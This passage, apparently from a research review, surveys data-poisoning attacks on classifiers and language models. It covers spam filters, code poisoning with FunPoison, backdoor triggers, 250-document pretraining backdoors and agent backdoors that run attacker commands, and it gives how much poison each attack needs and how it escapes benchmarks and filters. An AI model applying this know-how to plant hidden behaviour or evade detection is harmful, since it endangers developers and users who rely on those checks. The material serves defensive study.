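Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject on Negative Impact, which uses held-out messages to test one suspect message at a time. The owner draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the suspect message, and compares them on the 50. The owner repeats this five times and discards the suspect message if adding it made the filter significantly worse on average.

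A small experiment tested seven versions of the dictionary attack, each repeated 15 times, and 120 ordinary spam messages. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate test messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two values therefore caught all the attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam.

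The defence failed against what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, which blocks one particular message the victim has not yet received. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid might send the customer spam full of the names of the competitor's company, products and employees. When the bid arrives, the filter treats those names as signs of spam. But the defence tests the filter on old mail, where the names may hardly appear, so the filter's accuracy barely changes.

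The focused attack was harder to detect but didn't need fewer messages. When the attacker added 100 messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and correctly guessed half the target message's words, the filter misclassified the target only 32% of the time. The dictionary attack blocked more than a third of all legitimate mail with a smaller share of messages. The focused attack used much less text, though, because it needed only the words likely to appear in one message.

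In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) wrote that he already did something like Reject on Negative Impact by intuition when he trained a filter by hand. The method is much harder to apply to a large language model. Adding one suspect message to 20 others has a large effect on a spam filter, but one page among hundreds of millions has almost no effect on a language model, and nobody could retrain the model for each page. The nearest practical equivalent is to test whole datasets, as the Olmo team did.

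### From spam filters to neural networks

Later researchers attacked more complicated classifiers and often assumed a more powerful attacker. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) assumes that the attacker knows all of the victim's training data. The paper calls this assumption generally unrealistic but uses it to estimate the worst case, and notes that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

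Souri and colleagues noted that availability attacks on deep networks often require control over a large part of the training data, which is more than just knowing what the data contains. Someone who can change nearly every example is usually the dataset's owner, perhaps a photographer or programmer who wants to publish work without letting others train on it. An outsider who contributes a few pages to a web crawl lacks that control, so attacks that succeed with it are weak evidence about web poisoning.

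### Language models with clean twins

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how broad damage to language models grows with the poison rate. They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion weights, on web text with different amounts of poison. They compared each poisoned model with a model trained on clean data with the same design, training schedule and total number of training tokens.

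Each poisoned document imitated a conversation with a chatbot. The user's message contained an unusual Unicode character repeated ten times, and the reply was either random text or a French translation of part of an English document. Halder and colleagues inserted these documents at random places in the training data until they made up roughly the chosen share of the tokens, ε. They then measured perplexity on clean held-out text and calculated the relative increase:

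Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean twin) − 1.

The increase roughly followed a power law,

Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a.

C sets the scale of the damage, and the exponent a determines how fast the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than most studies of targeted attacks do, so the exponent matters when extending the curve downwards to estimate the damage from much less poison.

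### Why theory predicts squared growth

Under simple assumptions, the exponent should be 2. Suppose that training on clean data has found the best possible value for a weight. Near that point the clean loss is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so moving the weight a distance x raises the loss by ½hx², where h is the curvature of the bowl. Poison pulls the weight away from this point, with a force that is proportional to the poison rate. If the pull is εg, the model settles where

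hx = εg, so x = εg/h.

The clean loss at this new point is higher by

½h(εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h).

The weight moves in proportion to the poison rate, but the loss rises with the square of that distance. If 10% poison raises perplexity by 4%, 1% poison raises it by 0.04%. Halder and colleagues prove this for any number of weights, if the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction from the clean optimum.

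The table shows how strongly the exponent affects the rise in perplexity at lower poison rates. Each row assumes that 10% poison raises perplexity by 4%.

| Exponent | 10% poison | 1% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 0.13% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

In every row, the rise at 1% poison is below the roughly 3% needed to stand out from run-to-run variation in the small model from the previous section. But an attacker who wants to do slight, lasting harm with little poison would much prefer a low exponent.

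### Why the measured exponent was different

The exponents Halder and colleagues measured were generally not whole numbers, and they changed during training. They started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

One reason is that real training stops before the model reaches the bottom of the bowl. The loss still has a slope, s, at that point, so moving a distance x changes the loss by sx + ½hx². Since x is proportional to the poison rate ε, the sx term is too. At low poison rates sx is larger than ½hx², which gives an exponent of 1.

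The design of the experiment probably contributed too. The twins trained on the same total number of tokens, so a model with 10% poison saw about 10% less clean text. A model that is still improving does somewhat worse with less clean text, even if the poison itself does no harm. For small shares of poison, this effect should be roughly proportional to the amount of missing text.

Neither effect explains an exponent between 1 and 2. For this, Halder and colleagues point to the many combinations of weights that barely affect the loss. Training adjusts these combinations very slowly. Longer training lets the model learn more of the faint patterns in the clean data, but it also gives the poison more time to shift these weights. Suppose that the unlearned part of the clean signal shrinks with training time T as T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows as T^γ. Around the time when the two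 effects balance, the exponent is

a = 2β / (β + γ).

For example, a is about 1.33 when β = 1 and γ = 0.5. If the model learned the clean patterns extremely fast, β would be very large and a would return to 2. Measurements on a model with 168 million weights support the claim that a great many combinations have almost no effect on the loss. Halder and colleagues have not verified several of their other assumptions, and they present the explanation as plausible rather than established.

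Halder and colleagues also solved a simpler statistical model, in which each training example gives information about only one of many unknown quantities. When data is plentiful, many clean examples of each quantity dilute the poison. When data is scarce, a quantity may have only one or two clean examples, and a single poisoned example can ruin the estimate. With one choice of settings, damage is proportional to the poison rate when data is plentiful, but to its square root when data is scarce, so cutting the poison a hundredfold in the scarce case would reduce the damage only tenfold. They therefore warn that a curve fitted at higher poison rates may not hold at very low ones. A language model has plenty of data on common words and grammar but much less on obscure subjects, so a low poison rate might harm its knowledge of those subjects more than its average perplexity suggests.

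### Whether larger models are more sensitive

Halder and colleagues found that both C and a were higher in larger models by the end of their planned training. A higher C means more damage at high poison rates, but when a is higher, the damage falls faster as the rate drops. For an attacker with little poison, the increase in C therefore adds to the damage, while the increase in a reduces it.

A larger model with greater fitted sensitivity is not necessarily easier to damage with a small share of poison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, while a large one has C = 2 and a = 1.3. At a poison rate of 20%, perplexity rises by 20% in the small model and by about 25% in the large one. The increases are equal at a rate near 10%. At 1%, perplexity rises by 1% in the small model and by only 0.5% in the large one.

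Some of the apparent effect of model size could also come from longer training, since sensitivity changed during training. The formula that set the training budgets gives the largest model about 20 billion tokens, but its listed budget is 39.9 billion. Even the largest model is about 25 times smaller than Olmo 3, which trained on far more text.

The repeated character in the poison acted as a trigger, so the model could learn to produce random text or French after it and continue normally everywhere else. The poison was not meant to cause as much general damage as possible. An attacker with that goal would leave out the trigger and write poison that resembled ordinary pages. Such poison could do more harm than the fairly clumsy poison in this experiment.

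### Random tokens in the training data

*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies gibberish without a trigger. Web crawls pick up such text by accident, through decoding errors and neglected websites. The team trained models with the same design and size as the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. They added random tokens at rates of 1%, 5% and 20% to a clean dataset, OpenWebText, which contains about 8 billion tokens of web text.

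Noise at 5% raised the prediction loss on clean text by 0.2%, and noise at 20% raised it by about 1%. For a model with a loss of 3, perplexity would rise by about 0.6% and 3%. Quadrupling the noise increased the damage about fivefold, which implies an exponent of roughly 1.2. This estimate relies on two rounded figures, but it is much closer to proportional growth than to squared growth. The difference in loss shrank when the team compared models after the same amount of training on clean data, so some of the harm came from seeing less clean text.

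Ru and colleagues attribute the small effect to the lack of overlap between random tokens and real text. A model can tell from the preceding tokens whether it is reading random tokens or real text, so it can learn to predict each separately. Random tokens also contain few patterns to learn, and the model's loss on them fell very slowly during training. Ru and colleagues suggest that multilingual models succeed for a related reason, since text in one language may act as noise for another without ruining the model's performance in that language.

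Prediction loss did not capture all of the noise's effects. The team trained another model with 5% noise concentrated in a narrow range of token numbers, which made the noise easier to learn. This model had a lower loss on clean text than the one with evenly spread noise. But when the team used the models' internal features to classify text, it averaged 69.8% accuracy over four tasks, compared with 71.2% for the clean model.

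This is limited evidence that noise harms later tasks. The drop appeared with a simple linear classifier but not with a small neural network. Evenly spread noise caused no clear drop with either method, even at 20%. The noisy models also predicted text from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, and from Wikipedia slightly better than the clean model did.

### Poisoned code in fine-tuning data

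A broad attack on fine-tuning has worked with a modest share of poisoned data. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FunPoison, a method for people who publish code but object to others training models on it. FunPoison makes code worse for training while leaving it usable for programmers.

FunPoison takes short statements from real programs and repairs them until each compiles on its own. It removes any that might change the program's behaviour, for example by writing a file or altering shared data, and inserts the rest into functions at points that the program will execute. An insertion might create a list and check its size without using the result. The check stops automatic tools from deleting the list as unused. Xiao and colleagues poisoned 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a large Java library, and the library still passed all 57,764 of its tests.

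In the main experiment, the team fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a code model with 1.3 billion weights, on 100,000 Java functions. They measured how many of the 164 Java problems in the HumanEval-X test it solved at the first attempt. The original model solved 31%. Fine-tuning on clean code raised this to 38%, but fine-tuning with 10% of the functions poisoned lowered it to 20%. The 18-point gap between the two fine-tuned models is about five standard errors, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their results on individual problems, so chance in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it.

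Two larger models, both 7-billion-weight versions of CodeLlama, lost less. Each scored 8 points lower after poisoned fine-tuning than after clean fine-tuning, a difference of a little over two standard errors. On a second programming test, MBPP, the 1.3-billion-weight model scored 16% instead of 41%. The team tested poison rates of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, and the damage first became clear at 10%.

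The position of the inserted statements mattered more than their number. When Xiao and colleagues put the same kind of statements inside branches the program could never reach, poisoning 10% of the functions left the score at 38%, and poisoning every function lowered it only to 35%. The model never runs its training code, so the difference must come from what it learns from the text. In the harmful version, the useless statements sit between the steps of a real solution, and the model probably learns to write them there.

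CoProtector, an earlier and cruder method of protecting code, damages the syntax, splices in pieces of other programs, renames variables or reverses the meaning of comments. In the same experiment, the first three changes had a noticeable effect only when applied to the whole dataset, and reversing comments had no significant effect at any poisoning rate.

At a poison rate of 10%, the two best existing filters found 41% and 54% of the poisoned functions. They also discarded many clean ones, so the poison rate fell only to about 8%. Models trained on the filtered data still did worse than the original model. A developer could easily notice that fine-tuning had failed but still be unable to find the cause.

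### How much poison broad damage takes

For pretraining, these experiments support the argument's first premise when the poison is crude. In models much smaller than Olmo 3, Ru and colleagues found that random tokens making up 5% of the pretraining data changed the loss by about as much as ordinary variation between runs. At Olmo 3's scale, 5% is about 275 billion tokens, and an attacker would also have to get this gibberish past filters for low-quality text. Because the damage depends on the poison's share of the data, the amount required grows with the dataset. But for backdoors, Halder and colleagues cite evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents may be enough.

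The experiments don't establish how much poison a skilled attacker would need. Neither pretraining experiment used poison designed to cause the most harm, and FunPoison shows how much design can matter. Well-placed statements in 10% of functions did more damage than badly placed ones in all of them. Xiao and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in pretraining. If careful design reduced the required amount tenfold there too, an attacker who needed 275 billion tokens would still need 27.5 billion. Midtraining uses much less data and could be a more practical target, but these experiments did not test it.

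The premise is much weaker for small fine-tuning sets. The attack on the Java dataset required 10,000 poisoned functions, about five times as many as Apache Commons Lang contains. The owners of a few large libraries could together supply that many if the developer chose their code for the fine-tuning set.

Such an attack would still be easy to notice, because the developer can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. If the score falls from 31% to 20%, the developer can go back to the original and has lost only a short training run. A weaker attack that just cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning would be harder to recognise, since the developer might conclude that the dataset was not useful. That outcome would satisfy a programmer who wants to keep their code out of other people's models.

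## Experiments that plant narrow or hidden behaviour while accuracy holds

The argument's fourth premise is that narrow attacks take less effort than broad ones and do not show in ordinary tests. Researchers have planted narrow behaviour in classifiers of handwritten digits, faces and film reviews, and in language models with up to 13 billion weights. Their results support the claim about tests fairly well. The effort required depends on the behaviour. For one backdoor, 250 documents were enough, but the most effective attack that lasted through all later training used about half a million.

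### Flipped labels and a white square

Khan and Abusager tried a broad attack and a backdoor on the same small tasks. They trained three kinds of classifier on 8,000 pictures of handwritten digits or clothes and tested them on 2,000 others. For the broad attack, called label flipping, they gave some training pictures random wrong labels. For the backdoor, they put a small white square in the corner of some pictures and labelled them all as one class. Both attacks require control over labels. The table shows the results, in percent, when 20% of the training pictures were poisoned.

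| Task and classifier | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Attack success, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1 | 83.0 | 89.8 | 98.8 |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.0 | 79.1 | 82.9 | 99.6 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.8 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 100 |
| Clothes, logistic regression | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 98.7 |
| Clothes, linear SVM | 76.7 | 70.7 | 73.4 | 99.4 |
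| Clothes, random forest | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 100 |

The backdoor needed much less poison than this. With 400 poisoned pictures, or 5%, it worked at least 96.7% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.7 points.

Two results in the table don't fit the contrast between visible and hidden attacks. The random forest, which averages the votes of 100 decision trees, lost less than a point of accuracy when a fifth of its labels were wrong. A developer comparing two models on the same 2,000 pictures could not reliably detect such a small drop, but the attacker would have achieved almost nothing. The linear SVM lost 3.3 points on clothes when it learned the backdoor. That is more than the roughly 2.4 points such a test can reliably detect, ignoring variation between training runs, so a developer with a clean model for comparison might have noticed the drop.

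These tasks show that clean accuracy and attack success can change independently even in very simple models. They are weak evidence of how much poison a large language model would need, because 5% is far more than an outsider could realistically add to a pretraining dataset. The trigger was also easy to learn because ordinary digits leave that corner of the picture black, so the square resembles the unused direction in the proof by Peinemann and colleagues. These classifiers were trained only once, while a language model goes through several stages after pretraining that might erase a backdoor.

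An attacker doesn't always need to control the labels. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the attacker slightly altered training pictures but left their labels correct, and had no access to the victim's network. Poisoning 1% of the training set made the network misclassify a chosen picture more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues wrote that overall performance would not reveal such an attack.

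### Damage to one subgroup

An attack can also fall between these extremes and damage a model's answers for one kind of input, such as photographs of one group of people. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) measure such attacks by target damage, the rise in error on the subgroup, and collateral damage, the rise in error on everything else. The attack is an availability attack if the subgroup includes every input, and a targeted attack if it includes only one.

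The attacker in these experiments can add training examples but can't see the developer's data or alter inputs after release. The attacker has a separate dataset of the same kind and, in most experiments, knows the design of the developer's model.

Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier with 134 million weights on 25,000 pictures. They sorted similar pictures into 100 clusters and attacked one cluster at a time, adding about as many mislabelled pictures as the cluster had members. For the five most affected clusters, they added about 180 pictures on average, or 0.7% of the training set. Accuracy on those clusters fell by an average of 62 percentage points, and accuracy on all other pictures fell by 1.3 points.

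If a cluster makes up 0.7% of the test, a 62-point drop in accuracy on that cluster lowers overall accuracy by about 0.4 points (0.007 × 62). Damage to the other pictures lowers it by another 1.3 points. Most of the total drop of about 1.7 points is therefore a side effect, and a developer who noticed it might never learn which pictures the attacker was targeting.

Jagielski and colleagues also attacked BERT, a language model with 110 million weights that they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Accuracy outside the target clusters fell by only about half a point, less than in the image experiments, but the attack was also weaker. It lowered accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters by 13 points on average, or by 30 points with twice as much poison. In the image experiments, the damage to the worst-hit clusters dropped to about 16 points when the attacker chose the clusters with a different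 network from the developer's.

Subgroup attacks can do serious damage even when overall accuracy looks acceptable. In a model that predicted income from census records, poisoning reduced accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%. Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking for such damage with a carefully annotated test set, but the developer has to know which groups to annotate.

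### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether the success of pretraining poisoning depends on the poison's share of the data. Researchers had mainly described poison in terms of that share. If the share is what matters, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker has to supply more poison. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic.

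The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as many and twice as many tokens, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, using three random seeds for each setup.

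The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure its effect, Souly and colleagues had the model continue 300 openings of held-out documents with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model at its standard dataset size and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack remained about as strong even though the share fell more than twentyfold. With 500 documents, the backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models.

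Clean data probably dilutes this kind of poison so little because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model a different response to it. Poison meant to do broad damage, however, has to compete with clean text of the same kind. Souly and colleagues also point to evidence that larger models learn more from each example.

This backdoor needed between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. A more complicated behaviour might need more, so the experiments don't establish 250 as a universal threshold. The largest dataset contained 260 billion tokens, about a twentieth of what Olmo 3 used for pretraining.

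### Why 250 documents do not ruin a model

Souly and colleagues call the gibberish backdoor a denial-of-service attack, but the poisoned models fail only after the trigger and still write coherent text without it. The result is therefore no evidence that 250 documents can make a large model worse in general. An attacker might use such a backdoor to stop a model from giving useful answers about texts that contain a certain name. In Barreno and colleagues' older terminology, that would be a targeted availability attack.

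The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 tokens in total. One per cent of the largest model's data is 2.6 billion tokens, which would take about 1.5 million documents of the same length, roughly 6,200 times as many. For the smallest model on its standard 12 billion tokens, 1% would take only about 290 times as many. The ratio grows with the dataset because the number of poisoned documents stays at 250.

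This ratio compares amounts of poison, and 1% was chosen only for convenience. Nobody has shown that 1% is enough to damage the 13-billion-weight model. In the experiments by Ru and colleagues, even 5% random tokens hardly harmed a small model, so for crude poison the real ratio could be much higher than 6,200. Skilfully designed poison might lower it. At 420,000 tokens, however, the power law that Halder and colleagues measured for general damage predicts a rise in perplexity far too small to detect.

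### Other backdoors and ordinary benchmarks

To find out whether gibberish was a special case, Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor in Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training from a checkpoint halfway through the model's original run and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same batch (the group of examples used for one adjustment of the weights) made each less effective. The team suspects that the model needs several adjustments to learn the behaviour.

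In the Pythia experiments, the team also checked ordinary performance by running eight standard tests on the original model and on a version trained on five batches of pure poison followed by 995 clean ones. The average score changed by less than a tenth of a point. The largest fall was one point, on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. That is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the team's own LogiQA score for the clean model and the published score.

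Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger the model kept refusing, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. An outsider would have to get examples into the developer's fine-tuning set, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor. Souly and colleagues note that there has been less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to plant web pages.

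### What later training removes

Most attackers have little use for a backdoor that disappears before release. Souly and colleagues tested whether backdoors last by training poisoned versions of Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The language-switching backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed the poison into the data. All the versions had started with nearly perfect attack success, so measuring a backdoor straight after poisoning does not show how long it will last. The team compared only three settings, too few to explain the differences.

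Backdoors planted during pretraining may not survive later training. In 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights, then trained the models to follow instructions and give preferred answers. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of that work, gibberish backdoors seemed to survive, but most backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests did not. Souly's group reports that its own pretraining backdoors also failed to survive post-training. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a base model, and a developer who turned that model into a chatbot might remove the backdoor without knowing it existed.

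However, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family could survive safety training, especially in larger models. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so their result does not show what an outsider could achieve by adding web pages to the pretraining data.

### Commands on a user's computer

Some backdoors planted in pretraining do survive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targeted AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. After a trigger, the agent was meant to download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled, and the attacker could replace that program at any time. Such a backdoor would be worth far more to a criminal than one that makes a model output gibberish.

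The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned the models into agents through three further training stages that used only clean data. The attacker could add documents making up at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and knew nothing about the model's design or later training.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a file path containing the name of a particular company, which could appear in an ordinary request from someone working there. They ran each agent 32 times on every test request and counted the attack as successful on that request if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once.

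After all the clean training, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests with the ordinary path and 10.5% with the rare string. The rates were 51.9% and 4.0% for the model with 1.7 billion weights, and 13.1% and 2.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. Allowing so many attempts raises the rates, since an agent that issued the command in only 8% of single attempts would still score about 93%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a released agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

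Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. After the final stage, they also did about as well as the unpoisoned model on a test of writing commands. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

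Testing earlier would not have helped a developer much, even one who knew the trigger. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It became much stronger once clean fine-tuning had taught the model that format.

The team also tested lower poison rates with the rare string, using a single run of the 4-billion-weight model at each rate. Attack success fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The slight rise at the lowest rate is probably noise. The style of the documents mattered as much as their number. With the ordinary path and a poison rate of 0.1%, one style gave the 92.7% success rate and another gave only 3.2%.

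### False facts and brand preferences

Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated a behavioural poisoning attack by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of their work. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, attributes the risk to such models' reliance on unverified web text.

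*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 article on clinical use, appears to describe the same research. It reports that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. Even a medical benchmark can miss the damage if few of its questions concern the poisoned claims.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined how an outsider might get such claims into the data. They considered an attacker who uses automated tools to post comments on other people's web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the comments in pages that a public web crawl had already collected, then ran them through the filters used for Olmo 3's data.

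Three things have to go right for the attacker. The page must have a comment section, the comment must survive when software extracts the text from the page, and the page must then pass the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of each:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

About 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would therefore put a comment into the training data. Once a comment was in place, most of the losses came from the filters, which removed all but 5.5% of the pages. They removed pages with real comments almost as often, so they were mostly screening out low-quality pages, and the poison had little effect on what they removed. Graf and colleagues warn that other developers' filters may give different results, and that some sites may have protections against automated posting that their method could not detect.

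At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data, and only about 6,400 of the 190,000 would have comment sections. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. But the threshold of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents.

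The team measured the effect of such comments separately. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the results for the largest model, averaged over three pairs of companies.

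| Poison rate, by tokens | Preference before fine-tuning | Preference after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

A poison rate of 0.001% shifted the base model's preference by 11 points, but clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The remaining differences of two or three points are hard to distinguish from chance, because the test used only 20 sentence pairs for each pair of companies. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

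Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with backdoors surviving better in larger models. The difference between the attacks may explain this. Clean fine-tuning data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which could dilute a general preference, but probably nothing that contradicts a command tied to a particular trigger. The two experiments also used different fine-tuning data and ranges of model sizes, so they can't settle how a much larger model would behave.

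### What narrow attacks cost

The experiments look more alike when the poison is measured in tokens. The table below converts the poison rates into approximate token counts, assuming about 50 tokens per comment.

| Attack | Poisoned tokens | Documents or comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | 250 | Reliable in base models with up to 13 billion weights, but gone after post-training |
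| Preference for a company (Graf and colleagues) | 520,000 | 10,000 | 11-point shift in the base model, 2 points after fine-tuning |
| Harmful command, rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% success after all later training |
| Harmful command, rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 100 million | 500,000 | 10.5% success after all later training |
| Harmful command, ordinary path (Hu and colleagues) | 100 million | 500,000 | 92.7% success after all later training |

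About half a million tokens can noticeably change a base model, but none of these experiments shows that amount producing a strong effect in a finished product. The attack with the most obvious criminal use took about 240 times as many tokens as the gibberish backdoor, and 2,000 times as many documents. A better design might reduce this, and larger models might need less, but the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how much poisoned data an attacker would need for a usable backdoor.

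Even the attacks that needed the most poison used much less than crude broad damage would need. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data, while Ru and colleagues found that fifty times that share of random tokens had little effect. Premise 4 therefore holds when the comparison is with crude broad attacks on pretraining. It is less secure for fine-tuning, where FunPoison did broad damage by poisoning 10% of a modest dataset.

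An attacker also has to get the poison into the data. Hu's team assumed that it could place documents anywhere in the pretraining data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which Souly and colleagues note would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. This would be more than enough for the agent attack. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the newer version used for Olmo 3, so an attacker would now need many other sources. If the attacker used comments, filters would remove most of them. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues estimated, the attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments to get 10,000 into the data.

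### Ordinary tests and deliberate searches

The best evidence that narrow attacks go undetected in ordinary tests comes from Hu's and Souly's groups, because both compared poisoned models with clean ones. Such a comparison gives a developer the best chance of noticing poisoning, yet the benchmark scores did not expose it. Khan and Abusager's backdoors were nearly as well hidden, except for the one in the linear SVM. Subgroup attacks had side effects that left them only partly hidden. Graf's main experiments provide indirect evidence because they measured preferences rather than general accuracy.

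Passing an ordinary test is much easier than escaping detection by someone who suspects an attack. Khan and Abusager chose not to evaluate defences, and Souly and colleagues left detection methods to future work. Hu and colleagues predict that their poison would be hard for filters to recognise because it reads like ordinary technical writing. The filters in Graf's experiment were built to remove bad web pages. Her team also tested a newer step in data preparation, in which a language model rewrites web pages. This step removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies.

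Jagielski's group tested its attack against methods designed to find poison, with mixed results. On a classifier of face photographs, one method grouped training examples by the network's internal response to them and flagged all the poison. It also flagged so many clean pictures that it removed a quarter of the training set, and damage to the target fell only from 22 to 19 points. Another method found 45% of the poison, but the damage rose to 29 points. A third, which discards examples that the model fits badly, eliminated the damage to one subgroup but left another slightly worse off.

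Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on such defences. Suppose a dataset of n examples contains k separate subgroups, and a learning method uses only a subgroup's own examples to decide how to treat it. An attacker then needs at most n/k poisoned examples to change the result more often than not, and no automatic defence of this kind can prevent it. The proof does not cover defences that use human judgement. Real networks may also behave differently, and in the experiments no subgroup's accuracy fell to zero, even when there were twice as many poisoned examples as subgroup members.

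For language models, a developer could search for a backdoor by trying phrases that resemble possible triggers. In some of the Pythia experiments, phrases similar to the real trigger also set off the backdoor, so a developer could find it without guessing the exact trigger. But further clean training mostly removed this effect, so poison planted early in a run would be harder to find this way.

The attacker faces a similar difficulty in choosing a trigger. The rare string in the agent experiments would almost never appear in a developer's tests, but it worked on only a tenth of requests. The file path worked far better, but it appears naturally on the target company's computers. If that company tested the agent on its own files before using it, many of the test requests could contain the path. The bound by p would then give the attacker little protection, because p would no longer be small.

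## Developers' records: noticing bad runs, and missing them

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, the developer of a large model does not know in advance whether the data is poisoned. Some developers publish detailed records of their training runs, and a few companies have explained how a worse model or product got past their tests. The faults they describe were accidents, but a developer would use the same tools to notice poisoning.

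### Watching a training run

Developers watch the training loss, the model's prediction error on the batch it is currently learning from. The loss falls slowly in a healthy run, but sometimes it jumps, which is called a loss spike. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on efficient training, Google's engineers saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. They recovered by going back to a checkpoint about 100 steps (weight adjustments) before the spike and skipping the batch that triggered it. The engineers who trained OPT, an open model from Meta, had similar trouble and lowered the learning rate before restarting.

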